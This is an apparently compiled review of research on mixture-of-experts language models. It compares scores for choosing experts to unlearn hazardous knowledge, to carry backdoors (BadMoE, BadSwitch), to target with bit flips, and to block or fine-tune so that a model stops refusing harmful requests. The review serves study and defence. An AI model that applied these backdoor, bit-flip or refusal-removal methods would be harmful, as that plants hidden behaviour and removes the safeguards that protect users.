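*SEUF* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that ordinary unlearning in an MoE model fails to confine its changes to the experts that handle the unwanted knowledge. During training to make two MoE models forget hazardous knowledge, the routers gradually stopped selecting the experts that had handled it and selected others. The training then damaged those other experts, while the original ones, no longer selected, kept the knowledge. Freezing the routers didn't prevent this, because changing an expert in one layer alters the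 input to the next router.

The proposed remedy, SEUF, uses an activation-based score, each expert's average gate weight on a sample of the text to forget. It trains only the highest-scoring expert in the whole model and that expert's router. An extra loss term trains the router to keep selecting that expert.

The next table shows results for RMU, an unlearning method that pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards a random direction while holding its activations on general text steady. The hazardous questions come from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. The general questions come from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.

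| | Qwen1.5-MoE: hazardous | Qwen1.5-MoE: general | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: hazardous | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.9% | 59.8% | 38.0% | 55.5% |
| RMU, no selection | 26.1% | 35.6% | 25.3% | 45.4% |
| RMU, random expert | 35.1% | 59.5% | 27.2% | 51.8% |
| RMU, highest-scoring expert | 25.4% | 53.5% | 28.6% | 54.2% |

Comparing the highest-scoring expert with a random one shows what the score contributes. In Qwen, restricting the training to any one expert preserved general performance, but the model forgot well only when that expert had the highest score. In DeepSeek, training a random expert produced slightly more forgetting than training the highest-scoring one but lowered general accuracy by 2.4 more points, so the score made little difference. On a second benchmark, about knowledge of real people, training the highest-scoring expert produced much more forgetting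 than training a random one in both models, with no greater loss of general performance.

Modifying more experts reduced general accuracy more. At about the same level of forgetting, unlearning with gradient ascent left DeepSeek's general accuracy at 51.0% with one expert, 46.5% with six experts in the same layer, and 25.7% with the six highest-scoring experts across layers. The choice among high-scoring experts mattered less. Zhuang and colleagues ranked the top-scoring experts from each layer against one another, and general accuracy was almost the same for the first three. It dropped sharply only for those near the bottom of the ranking.

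#### Experts built to be removed

All the methods so far look for knowledge wherever training happened to put it. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, instead move hazardous knowledge into new experts that a developer can delete before releasing the model. Their method, REX, still begins with an activation-based score:

1. For every expert, compute how often the router selects it on hazardous text, minus how often the router selects it on general text.
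2. In each layer, copy the eight experts with the largest differences, and scale down the originals to weaken the hazardous knowledge in them.
3. Train on both kinds of text. Hazardous text updates only the new experts, and general text updates only the original ones, with the new experts blocked. Extra terms in the loss steer each kind of text to its own experts.
4. Delete the new experts, and use RMU to suppress hazardous knowledge that is left in the rest of the model.

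The subtraction in the first step excludes experts that are highly active on all text. But the score only provides a starting point, and most of the separation comes from training.

Jin and colleagues tested REX on three models with 128 or 256 experts per layer. Accuracy on the biology part of WMDP fell from 79–83% to 30–34%, and accuracy on MMLU fell by 4 to 6 points. On the cybersecurity part, accuracy fell from 51–59% to 26–29%, with a loss of 1 to 2.4 points on MMLU. The paper's summary gives a smaller MMLU loss for biology on one model, under 3 points, because it compares the model with and without the new experts and so leaves out the damage done before they were deleted.

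A control confirms that the new experts hold hazardous knowledge. Before the RMU step, deleting them from Intern-S2, one of the models, lowered biology accuracy from 79.4% to 64.3%. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts lowered it only to 78.9%, averaged over five draws. MMLU accuracy was about 82% after either deletion.

The next table shows the effects of deletion and RMU separately in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. It also shows the results after further training on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, from which Jin and colleagues had removed the life-science material.

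| | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| Deletion only | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| RMU only | 41.6% | 81.8% |
| Deletion and RMU | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| RMU only, then further training | 78.8% | 82.0% |
| Deletion and RMU, then further training | 63.0% | 79.4% |
| Further training with the new experts put back, then deletion | 42.8% | 78.7% |

Before further training, RMU alone removes more than deletion does and damages general performance less. Further training then almost eliminates RMU's effect, even though the training data contain no biology. Deletion makes the removal last longer, especially when the new experts are present during further training and can absorb what the model relearns about hazardous subjects.

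Only someone who has the new experts can train the model that way. The second-to-last row applies to anyone who downloads the public version and gives it ordinary further training. Accuracy then climbs back to 63.0%, which reverses about 60% of the original drop but is still well below the 78.8% for RMU alone.

Most of the drop in general performance is in neighbouring subjects. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the MMLU questions but account for 57% to 75% of the drop in the three models. In Intern-S2, accuracy on these subjects was 68.2% after deletion and RMU, compared with 85.8% after RMU alone. On all other subjects, accuracy was 83.2% after deletion and RMU and 84.2% after RMU alone.

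## Which scores have been tested in attacks that alter a model's weights?

Researchers have compared scores for backdoor attacks, which add a hidden behaviour and leave the rest of the model intact, and for bit-flip attacks, which corrupt a few stored bits, usually just to break the model.

### Backdoors

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a hidden trigger, such as a particular word, and then does what the attacker chose. For example, a model that sorts film reviews might label ordinary reviews correctly but label every review containing the trigger as positive. In *BadMoE*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) describe how an attacker could reach users by downloading a public model, adding a backdoor and republishing it as an improved version.

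The attacker wants a high attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs that produce the chosen behaviour. The attacker also wants to preserve clean accuracy, the accuracy on inputs without the trigger, because a visible drop would reveal the attack.

The attack success rate (ASR) means little without the clean accuracy. If the attacker wants reviews labeled positive, a broken model that labels every review positive has an ASR of 100%, but its clean accuracy is 50% if half the reviews are positive. When computing the ASR, Wang and colleagues leave out inputs whose correct label is already the one the attacker wants. If they kept them, a perfect model with no backdoor would have an ASR of about 50% on a balanced two-class test.

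### The comparison in BadSwitch

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks for the Trigger?*, compared gradient-based and activation-based scores for choosing which experts should carry a backdoor. Their attack, BadSwitch, has its own score. For each expert, they compute the average gradient on triggered inputs, t, and the average gradient on clean inputs, c. The score is

‖t − c‖ + α · ‖t‖ / (‖c‖ + ε)

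The first part of the score is the distance between the two averages. The second is the ratio of their sizes multiplied by a weight α, with a small constant ε to prevent division by zero. If c is (3, 0) and t is (0, 4), the distance is 5 and the ratio is about 1.33, so the score is about 6.33 when α = 1.

This contrastive score adds a difference to a ratio, and only the difference changes with the scale of the gradients. If every gradient in the example were a hundred times smaller, the difference would shrink to 0.05 while the ratio stayed at 1.33, so the ratio would determine almost all of the score.

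The test used Switch Transformer, which has eight experts per layer and sends each token to one of them. The task was to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, so guessing would score about 50%. Without a backdoor, the model classified 86.25% of sentences correctly.

| Experts chosen by | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| BadSwitch score | 86.75% | 90.39% |
| Gradient mean | 55.56% | 100% |
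| Gradient variance | 55.56% | 97.73% |
| Activation mean | 58.33% | 93.18% |
| Activation variance | 63.89% | 100% |
| Random choice 1 | 81.48% | 53.42% |
| Random choice 2 | 82.47% | 42.03% |

Only the BadSwitch score combines a high attack success rate with normal accuracy. Zhao and colleagues conclude that using the other four scores lowers clean accuracy in exchange for a stronger backdoor, and that choosing experts by gradients is crucial. Their other results cast doubt on both conclusions.

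#### A collapsed model

With the four alternative scores, accuracy was near chance and the attack success rate (ASR) was near 100%. A model that labels almost everything "positive" would produce the same pattern, since that was the attack's target label. If that happened, these models had stopped classifying inputs and had no working backdoor to compare.

Two simpler attacks that don't select experts led to the same collapse on this model and task, both ending with an accuracy of 51% and an ASR of 100%. Training a backdoor into Switch Transformer seems to break it easily, so a bad choice of experts isn't needed to explain the collapse.

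The random choices failed in the opposite way. They kept most of the accuracy but produced a low ASR. Zhao and colleagues don't say whether they excluded triggered reviews that were already positive. If they included them, a model with no backdoor would also have an ASR of roughly 42% to 53%.

#### Unstable results

When the BadSwitch score was used to select experts, changing only the number selected moved clean accuracy between 50% and 89%, with no steady trend. That range is as wide as the gap between the BadSwitch score and the alternative scores. If each alternative was tested with only one number of experts, a different number might have made it competitive.

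Selecting all eight experts in each layer, which makes no use of the score, gave an accuracy of 88.92% and an ASR of 87.01%. Accuracy was 2.2 points higher than in the main result and the ASR was 3.4 points lower, so choosing experts by score improved the attack very little.

The paper also reports three different attack success rates (ASRs) for what appears to be the same default setting: 90.39%, 78.44% and 69.87%. These match the results of a single training run after its first, sixth and fifth passes over the data, respectively. The ASR averaged about 80% over the run's ten passes. The comparison of scores uses the highest value, 90.39%, which came with the run's lowest clean accuracy. Zhao and colleagues don't say which pass produced the other scores' results.

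#### The size of the test

The decimals in the reported percentages suggest that the scores weren't all evaluated on the same test. Zhao and colleagues describe a test set of 800 examples, about half of them triggered. The main result fits this description, since 360 correct answers out of 415 is 86.75%, 348 successes out of 385 is 90.39%, and 415 and 385 add up to 800.

None of the alternatives' figures below 100% is possible with 415 clean and 385 triggered examples. They do fit 36 and 44:

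| Experts chosen by | Clean examples correct, of 36 | Successful triggers, of 44 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient mean | 20 | 44 |
| Gradient variance | 20 | 43 |
| Activation mean | 21 | 41 |
| Activation variance | 23 | 44 |

The totals of 36 clean and 44 triggered examples are an inference from rounded percentages, and multiples of them would fit too. A test with 360 clean and 440 triggered examples would even add up to 800, but every count would then have to be a multiple of ten, which is unlikely by chance. The results for the two random choices fit neither pair of totals.

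If the alternatives were tested on only about 80 examples, the differences between them are negligible. The results for the mean and variance of gradients differ by one triggered example, and those for the mean and variance of activations differ by two clean examples and three triggered ones. Random guessing would get at least 20 of 36 right about 31% of the time, and at least 23 right about 7% of the time.

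The comparison therefore can't rank mean against variance, or gradients against activations. What the two variance scores measured is also unclear, because Zhao and colleagues describe them as variances but label them "diff" and give no formula. The gap between 87% and 56–64% is too large for a small test set to explain, so only the BadSwitch score ended with a working classifier in these runs. Finding out whether the score was the reason would take repeated runs with different random seeds and the same test set.

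#### Without control of the router

BadSwitch restricts triggered inputs to the selected experts both during training and when the model is in use. Wang and colleagues point out that someone who only publishes a model can't control its router afterwards. They adapted BadSwitch to work with normal routing and tested it on Mixtral-8x7B, OLMoE and DeepSeek-MoE. Its attack success rate was between 0% and 15.7% across six tasks. They were promoting a rival attack and used different models, so a better adaptation may exist. Still, an expert with a distinctive gradient is of little use to an attacker if the router doesn't select it.

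### Choosing experts by how little they are used

The BadMoE attack uses an activation-based score and puts its backdoor in the lowest-ranked experts, which the router rarely selects on the target task. It targets these experts because changing them should hardly affect ordinary inputs.

Wang and colleagues tested this choice more carefully than Zhao and colleagues tested theirs. They compared rarely used experts with moderately used, heavily used and random ones, kept all other settings the same, and ran each version with three random seeds. They tested two backdoors, one that made the model insult the user and one that made it assign news articles to the wrong topic. The table gives the average ASR and its standard deviation.

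| Experts chosen | Mixtral: insult | OLMoE: insult | Mixtral: topic | OLMoE: topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least used | 97.8 ± 2.3% | 99.5 ± 0.5% | 99.6 ± 0.7% | 100 ± 0% |
| Moderately used | 96.2 ± 3.2% | 74.7 ± 8.4% | 97.6 ± 1.4% | 91.9 ± 4.0% |
| Most used | 84.5 ± 5.3% | 94.7 ± 2.1% | 100 ± 0% | 97.2 ± 4.0% |
| Random | 80.8 ± 16.8% | 95.3 ± 2.5% | 97.7 ± 1.6% | 98.4 ± 0.9% |

Targeting the least used experts gave the highest attack success rate (ASR) in three of the four columns and nearly tied for the highest in the fourth. But ASR doesn't rise steadily as use falls. In OLMoE, targeting moderately used experts gave the lowest ASR on both tasks, well below targeting the most used ones. Choosing experts at random came within five points of the best result in every column except the insult task in Mixtral, where the random results varied by far more than five points.

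These results don't support the stated reason for choosing idle experts. Clean performance was about the same whichever experts carried the backdoor. On the topic task, for example, accuracy was between 92.0% and 92.8% for all four choices in both models. In another test, Wang and colleagues picked two experts that were rarely used on the target task but were the two most used in their layer for summarising conversations. Summary quality didn't fall.

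When Wang and colleagues restored the original weights of the two selected experts, the insult attack went from succeeding on at least 98% of triggered inputs to failing on all 200. Restoring two other experts changed nothing. This confirms that training put the backdoor in the selected experts, as intended, but not that those experts were especially suitable. Training every expert gave almost the same attack success rate as training only the selected two (96.3% versus 97.8% in Mixtral, and 99.8% versus 99.5% in OLMoE), so ranking the experts hardly mattered, as with BadSwitch.

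### Bit flips and the pruning scores

A computer stores each weight as a row of bits, each 0 or 1. A bit-flip attack changes a few of these bits in memory, through a hardware fault or malicious software, without any training. Flipping the bit that holds the sign turns a weight of 0.5 into −0.5. An attacker can usually flip only a handful of bits among billions, so the attack depends heavily on how well the score ranks them.

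Most of these attacks aim to ruin the model, so the attacker has no preserved performance to worry about and needs no contrastive score. The most important weights overall are the right targets, and pruning scores already look for them. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, make the connection exact. Removing a weight w moves it by −w, while flipping its sign moves it by −2w. With the first-order term at zero, the second-order estimate of the rise in loss becomes

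½ · h · (2w)² = 2 · h · w²

This is four times the Optimal Brain Damage score, so the ranking is the same and the attacker simply starts from the other end.

If the curvature h is the same for every weight, ranking by weight size also gives the same order and needs no data or passes through the network. If the curvature differs between weights, ranking by size can be misleading, as ranking by variance can be when pruning neurons.

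#### Gradient ranking since 2019

The best-known early method, the Bit-Flip Attack by Rakin, He and Fan (2019), uses gradients to choose which bits to flip. It needs sample data, and it takes many passes through the network because it ranks the candidate bits again after every flip.

Galil and colleagues compared the 2019 method with two simpler rankings on image classifiers. One ranks weights by size alone, and the other combines size with an estimate of each weight's effect, computed from a single backward pass on random input. The results depended heavily on the model. In ResNet-50, five flips removed 99.7% of the original accuracy with the 2019 method and 40.4% with weight size, while a single flip removed 99.4% with the combined score. (The paper's text gives 11 flips for the 2019 method, but its tables give five.) In the vision transformer ViT-B/16, weight size was more effective than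 the 2019 method, with five flips removing 99.3% and 30.1% respectively.

One study compared weight size, gradient times weight, curvature and a combined score on 48 image classifiers. No individual score was best on every model, as some models were more vulnerable to flips chosen by curvature and others to flips chosen by size. The combined score was the most reliable across the set.

#### Weight size against a combined score in language models

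Galil and colleagues counted how many sign flips it took to remove at least 90% of language models' accuracy on 50 mathematics problems. They ranked the weights in either some or all of the layers.

| Model | Weights ranked | Weight size | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Some layers | 2 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | All layers | 7 | Not within 100 |
| Qwen3-4B | Some layers | Not reached | 28 |
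| Qwen3-4B | All layers | 14 | 4 |
| Nemotron Nano 8B | Some layers | 32 | 17 |
| Nemotron Nano 8B | All layers | 87 | Not within 100 |

Galil and colleagues present the combined score as an improvement, and it was one on image models. On these language models, however, including the gradient helped in three of the six comparisons and hurt in the other three.

One possible reason is that the combined score adds the size of the weight to a term that depends on the gradient, and the two are on different scales. If gradients are a thousand times larger in one layer than in another, the gradient term can dominate the score in the first layer and have almost no effect in the other. Ranking all the layers together makes this worse, and both of the combined score's outright failures occurred with that kind of ranking.

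This is also a weak test of gradients in general, because Galil and colleagues computed the gradient of the sum of the model's outputs on one random input, rather than the gradient of its loss on real text. They didn't test an activation-based score such as Wanda, which would be a natural comparison.

Both rankings did far better than random selection. After 100 random sign flips, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell only from 86% to 80%, and Nemotron Nano's from 94% to 92%.

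#### Large changes and small gradients

A gradient estimates the effect of a small change to a weight, but a bit flip can change a weight by a large amount. Several recent attacks on language models therefore combine the gradient with the size of the change that a flip would cause. *SBFA* (2025) does this while keeping the altered weight within the normal range for its layer, and reports that one flip can bring a language model close to random guessing. *TFL* (2026) uses the same kind of score to change one chosen behaviour with limited side effects, which is a harder aim.

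The reason for including the size of the change is the same as for preferring |w·g| to |g| in pruning. *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) replaced its usual search with a ranking by gradient size alone and found the ranking less effective. *SilentStriker* (2025) relies partly on exact measurement, simulating the attack on each part of the model and comparing the results before choosing a part.

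An attack may not need gradients to cause general damage. *Invisible Hands* (2025) used no gradients, data or weight values to find weights whose corruption wrecks a language model, and the damage carried over from one task to others. A gradient search may also be too slow for MoE models. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) considers the 2019 method infeasible at billions of parameters because every candidate bit needs its own forward pass. It instead attacks routers and scores flips with an activation-based measure, the change in how often an expert is selected.

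#### When any flip will do

A study that uses only very destructive bit flips can't separate good scores from bad ones, because almost any choice of weight would cause severe damage. Galil and colleagues tested flips of a bit that changes a weight's scale instead of its sign. One such flip reduced each of the three language models to 0% accuracy under both rankings, but a single random flip also reduced Qwen3-30B-A3B from 78% to 6%.

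A single random trial is also a poor baseline for milder damage, because the effects vary widely between trials. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) corrupted random bits of OPT-125M, a small language model, in 500 trials. Most trials left perplexity close to normal, but 26 (5.2%) pushed it above 100, and the worst reached 6,442.

*Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) compared bit flips across many inputs and found that the drop in accuracy doesn't fully describe their effects. This may not matter much for an attack meant to ruin the model, but a targeted attack depends on what happens to all the outputs it doesn't target.

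#### Two flips in a mixture-of-experts model

The two sign flips that brought Qwen3-30B-A3B to 0% were in different experts, both in early layers. This is surprising because the model runs only a few of its experts on each token. Galil and colleagues suggest that the corrupted outputs spread to later tokens through attention, so an expert can ruin an answer without running on every token.

In a related test with a scale-changing flip, the damaged expert ran on only 4.14% of the tokens, yet the answer was gibberish from its first words. However, that flip made the weight non-finite, which could break a model almost wherever the weight was. The sign flips are better evidence because they don't change the weight's size. The super experts that Su and colleagues found in this model, which have unusually large outputs, are also in early layers, so ranking by weight size may have selected them.

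## Which scores find the experts that refusals depend on, and why do studies disagree?

Safety training teaches chat models to refuse harmful requests. If much of that behaviour depends on a few experts, someone who downloads an MoE model could weaken its refusals by changing only those experts, and a developer would want to know which ones to protect. Two studies from 2026 compared gradient-based and activation-based scores for finding these experts. The gradient-based score did better in almost every comparison in the study that blocked experts, but it did clearly worse than a simple measure of routing in the study that fine-tuned them.

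### Blocking experts in five models

Siddiky and colleagues scored every expert in five MoE models on 500 benign and 500 malicious prompts. Their activation-based score was routing frequency, and their gradient-based score was the average absolute gradient over an expert's row of router weights. They made both scores contrastive by subtracting an expert's average score on the benign prompts from its average on the malicious ones. They then blocked the top-ranked experts and counted refusals on 100 other malicious prompts.

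For each model, they took five sets of experts from the top of the gradient ranking. These sets handled about 1% to 5% of the routing on malicious prompts. They made three comparisons between each set and experts chosen by routing frequency, matching the number of experts, the share of routing traffic, or the number of experts in every layer.

Blocking the gradient-ranked experts lowered refusals more than blocking the frequency-ranked ones in 24 of 25 cases when the two sets had the same number of experts, and in 24 of 25 when they handled the same amount of traffic. The exception both times was the smallest set in Qwen3-30B-A3B, where blocking the gradient-ranked experts removed only one refusal. When the sets were matched by layer, the gradient ranking did better in 23 cases and tied in two. This control was useful because 56% of the gradient-ranked experts were in the last third of the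 layers, compared with 29% of the frequency-ranked ones. Blocking the gradient-ranked experts also lowered refusals more than the average of ten random selections in every case.

The table shows refusals out of 100 with the largest set blocked.

| Model | Experts blocked | Before | Gradient | Frequency, layers matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 11 of 256 | 58 | 56 | 56 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 53 of 1,440 | 94 | 82 | 92 |
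| DeepSeek-MoE | 35 of 1,728 | 82 | 59 | 78 |
| OLMoE | 21 of 1,024 | 34 | 9 | 44 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 57 of 6,144 | 94 | 74 | 93 |

The 25 cases are not independent, because they come from only five models, the larger sets contain the smaller ones, and all the comparisons reuse the same gradient results. It is safer to count by model. With the largest set, the gradient leads by at least ten prompts in four of the five models and has no lead in Mixtral. Blocking more experts also didn't always remove more refusals. In Mixtral, blocking five gradient-ranked experts removed nine refusals, but blocking eleven removed only two.

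Blocking the gradient-ranked experts reduced refusals most in OLMoE, by 74%. Blocking random or frequency-ranked experts made this model refuse more often at every set size. But the unmodified model refused only about a third of the prompts, so the 74% drop amounts to 25 refusals, close to DeepSeek's 23.

Siddiky's earlier study of Mixtral, *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, blocked experts used more for benign prompts, while the newer one blocked experts used more for malicious prompts. Refusals fell in both studies, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Mixtral's refusals depend on a distinct group of experts for harmful requests.

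In the newer study, Siddiky and colleagues computed the loss on the prompt alone. They point out that this loss isn't a refusal objective, but they don't explain why its gradient finds experts that affect refusals.

The malicious prompts used for ranking came from AdvBench and the benign ones from AEGIS2.0, so the subtraction also picks up differences in style, length and topic between the two datasets. These differences probably don't explain the whole result, because the test prompts came from AEGIS2.0, and a ranking that captured only the style of AdvBench would be unlikely to work on them.

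The effect of blocking gradient-ranked experts on general performance is unknown. Blocking them produced no degraded text, and the models still answered all 100 benign test prompts. But Siddiky and colleagues didn't test knowledge or reasoning, and fluent, relevant answers can be wrong.

### Tuning experts in one model

Zhang, Li and colleagues (*RASET*, 2026) fine-tuned experts instead of blocking them and left the router's weights unchanged. They compared four scores on DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat, a model with about 16 billion parameters. They used each score to select five experts, then trained those experts in the same way to answer harmful requests. Two of the scores use a refusal loss, which is the loss on the text of a refusal that follows a harmful prompt.

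- The routing score is an expert's average gate weight on harmful prompts.
- The contrastive routing score subtracts half of the expert's average gate weight on benign prompts.
- The gradient score is the average absolute gradient of the refusal loss with respect to the expert's router logit.
- The ablation score is the rise in the refusal loss when the expert's output is zero.

Their strictest measure counts an answer only if a classifier judges it harmful, the text is readable, and a language model rates it as on topic and specific. On 150 answers, this measure agreed with the majority of human raters 95% of the time.

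| Score | Harmful | Harmful and readable | Harmful, readable and specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive routing | 92.5% | 90.0% | 61.5% |
| Routing | 87.5% | 84.5% | 58.5% |
| Gradient | 60.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |
| Ablation | 48.5% | 30.0% | 20.5% |

Tuning five random experts gave 8.2% on the strictest measure, averaged over three draws, so even the ablation score did better than random selection. The percentages in the table are all multiples of 0.5, which is consistent with a test of 200 prompts. If the test did use 200 prompts, the gradient score trails the plain routing score by 31 prompts, which is too large a gap to be explained by the choice of prompts. The two routing scores differ by only six prompts, which could easily be due to chance.

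Using five experts may have favoured contrastive routing, because Zhang and colleagues chose the number at which that method did best on this model. With nine experts, its result fell to 45.5%, close to the gradient score's 43%. The gradient score might also have done better with a number chosen to suit it.

Tuning the experts chosen by contrastive routing lowered accuracy on a sample of exam questions from 58% to 50%. Tuning random experts lowered it to 35% and removed fewer refusals. Zhang and colleagues give no such figures for the gradient and ablation scores.

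### Possible reasons for the disagreement

In the tuning study, the plain routing score did better than the gradient score without using contrast, so contrast can't be why the gradient score did worse. Raising the weight of the contrast subtraction from zero to one never changed the routing score's result by more than three points.

But subtracting the benign score may matter more for gradients. In the earlier Mixtral study, benign and harmful prompts shared eight of their top ten experts when ranked by gradient, but only three when ranked by routing frequency. Without the subtraction, a gradient ranking may consist mostly of experts that matter for any prompt. Siddiky and colleagues subtracted the benign score but Zhang and colleagues didn't, which may have put the gradient at a disadvantage in the tuning study.

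The gradient found refusal experts well when it was computed from a loss on the prompt and badly when it was computed from a refusal loss, which is the opposite of what one would expect. A possible reason is that models refuse in stock phrases, and words that a model predicts with near certainty add little to the gradient.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gradient and ablation scores select experts that affect the surface wording of refusals or the general quality of the text. The ablation results fit the second possibility. After the experts selected by the ablation score were tuned, 38% of the answers judged harmful were unreadable, compared with 3% for contrastive routing.

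The studies also computed gradients with respect to different quantities. One used router weights, and its gradients from different tokens can cancel. Zhang and colleagues used router logits and took the absolute value at each token, which prevents this cancellation.

A more important mismatch is that neither gradient describes the weights that the tuning study changed. A router gradient measures how the loss would respond if the router gave an expert more or less weight, while tuning changes what the expert computes. Jin and colleagues, whose work on router drift gives the formula for the router gradient, also derive the gradient for an expert's own weights. For one token, it is

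p · Jᵀd

where p is the expert's gate weight, d is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, and J describes how the expert's output changes with its weights. Unlike the router gradient, this formula doesn't compare the expert's output with the layer's mixture. If the two are equal, the router gradient is zero, yet training the expert can still change the layer's output. A ranking by router gradient could therefore put an expert last even though it is a good choice for tuning.

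#### Use for tuning, influence for blocking

The formula suggests that the two studies may disagree because tuning and blocking depend on different experts. A token that isn't routed to an expert contributes nothing to that expert's gradient, and other tokens contribute in proportion to the gate weight. Tuning can therefore change the answer to a harmful request only through experts that process the request's tokens. Blocking works only on experts whose removal changes the answer, and these may not be the most used ones.

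The results for random experts fit this. Five random experts in a whole model process few tokens, and tuning them had little effect. By contrast, in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tuned 10% to 15% of the experts to strengthen refusals. Tuning random experts also reached the training goal, although the models then refused many more harmless requests. OLMoE routes each token to eight of the 64 experts in each layer, so with that many experts tuned at random, a token passes through about one tuned expert per layer.

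Liang and colleagues also compared experts chosen by integrated gradients with those chosen by a difference in routing frequency. The share of harmless responses to attacks differed by at most two percentage points. The comparison is a weak test of the hypothesis because the two sets of experts largely overlapped.

A proper test would rank the experts in one model, on one set of prompts, by both contrastive routing frequency and a contrastive gradient, then separately block and tune the same number of top experts from each ranking. The hypothesis predicts that frequency will work better for tuning and the gradient for blocking. If the gradient worked better for both, its failure in the tuning study was probably due to the refusal loss or the missing contrast. If it worked worse for both, differences in the models or data would more likely explain why the studies disagree.

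Tuning random experts that receive the same traffic as the frequency-ranked ones would show whether tuning needs anything beyond traffic. A harmless behaviour, such as answering in French, would work as well as refusals for this test. The experiment should cover several models, because the gradient's advantage in blocking ranged from zero in Mixtral to 35 prompts in OLMoE, and the tuning comparison used only one model.

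### Topic and intent

All these comparisons assume that some experts are specific to harmful requests or refusals. Zhang and colleagues argue that routing mostly depends on the topic of the text. For each pair of texts, they counted how many of the eight most heavily weighted experts in each layer were the same, then averaged the counts over layers.

| Texts compared | Shared experts, of 8 |
|---|---|
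| Refusing and complying with the same harmful prompt | 7.2–7.9 |
| Refusing different harmful prompts | 5.3–6.7 |
| Coding prompts with and without a prefix that induces refusal | 7.0 |
| Translation prompts with and without the prefix | 7.7 |
| Coding and translation prompts, both with the prefix | 2.9 |

The ranges in the first two rows cover three models. *RARE* (2026) also reports, from similar tests, that a change of topic alters the routing much more than a change from complying to refusing. The comparisons with and without a prefix are weaker evidence than they look, because the two prompts in each pair share most of their words.

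Zhang and colleagues also rewrote harmful prompts as harmless ones on a similar topic, such as asking how to get a legal identity instead of how to steal one. The distance between routing probabilities, which is zero when they are identical, was 0.10 between a prompt and its rewrite, and about 0.23 between two random harmful prompts or two random harmless ones. Changing the intent therefore moved the routing more than 40% as far as switching to an unrelated prompt, though the paper lists only seven pairs, and some of the rewrites also change the topic.

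If routing mostly follows topic, an expert that runs more often on malicious prompts may handle computer security or chemistry and have no special role in refusals. Tuning it can still weaken refusals, because harmful requests pass through it. After the tuning in *RASET*, an average of 5.7 of the top eight experts on harmful prompts stayed the same, although the models now answered many requests they had previously refused. Refusals therefore seem to depend at least partly on what the experts compute, not just on which ones run.

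Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, tested supposed safety experts another way, by steering, which shifts a model's activations along a chosen direction while it runs. They computed the direction from the output of one expert at a time, as the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts.

They took the experts whose routing frequency differed most between harmful and harmless prompts and compared them with experts drawn at random from the rest. The table gives the average share of 25 harmful prompts that the model answered, first for the supposed safety experts and then for the random ones.

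| System prompt | GPT-OSS 20B | Mixtral-8x7B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32%, 12% | 25%, 23% | 27%, 28% |
| Short instruction to refuse | 20%, 10% | 4%, 21% | 33%, 27% |
| Longer safety guidelines | 19%, 13% | 6%, 13% | 41%, 41% |

The supposed safety experts beat randomly chosen experts by more than chance would explain only in GPT-OSS. In Mixtral, randomly chosen experts did better whenever there was a system prompt.

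Single experts carry information about refusals. Steering with the best one from the routing-selected group recovered an average of 78% of the effect of steering with a whole layer's output, across the models and system prompts. But routing frequency was a poor guide to which expert would work best.

However, this study measured frequency crudely. It counted only the highest-ranked expert for each of the last five tokens of a prompt, although GPT-OSS runs four experts per token with nearly equal weights. Marbut and colleagues also compared only experts that had already passed a first test of their steering directions, which could hide any advantage that routing frequency gave at that stage. Steering also differs from blocking or tuning an expert, so an expert's output might be a poor source of a steering direction even if the model can't refuse without that expert.

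### Detecting harm and producing a refusal

*SAFEX* (2025) responds to the objection about topic by separating experts that detect harmful content from experts that control the response. The method ranks experts by how often the router selects them, once on harmful requests and once on the same requests rewritten to get past safety training. It classifies experts near the top of both rankings as detection experts and those near the top only for the original requests as control experts.

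The rewritten requests keep the harmful aim, but the models refuse only 45% to 52% of them, compared with 71% to 94% of the originals. Comparing the two sets therefore removes many topic experts that a comparison with benign prompts would leave in. However, it may also select some experts that respond to plain wording and have nothing to do with refusing.

Marbut and colleagues suggest that this distinction could explain their result. Their frequency measure used the end of the prompt, so it may have found detection experts when effective steering needed control experts.

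Refusals may depend on only a few control experts, which would be consistent with the finding that refusing and complying use nearly the same experts. In the version of Qwen3-30B-A3B that Zhang and colleagues tested, an overlap of 7.18 out of eight experts in 48 layers leaves about 39 places where the top experts differed. *SAFEX* identified only 12 control experts in that model family.

The next table compares the drop in refusals from blocking these control experts with the largest drop that Siddiky and colleagues got from gradient-ranked experts in the same four models.

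| Model | Control experts blocked | Drop | Gradient-ranked experts blocked | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 | 19.6 points | 5 | 9 points |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5 | 22.4 points | 31 | 12 points |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 5 | 20.8 points | 35 | 23 points |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 | 22.0 points | 57 | 20 points |

With far fewer experts, a routing-frequency score did about as well as the gradient-based score in two models and better in the other two. The studies used different prompts, so small differences between their results mean little. Still, which prompts are contrasted may matter as much as the choice between gradients and activations.

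Results also depend on how the calibration data is sampled. *SAFEX* draws several random samples of prompts and keeps only the experts that rank near the top in every sample. Without this step, blocking 15 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B lowered refusals by 7 points instead of 22.

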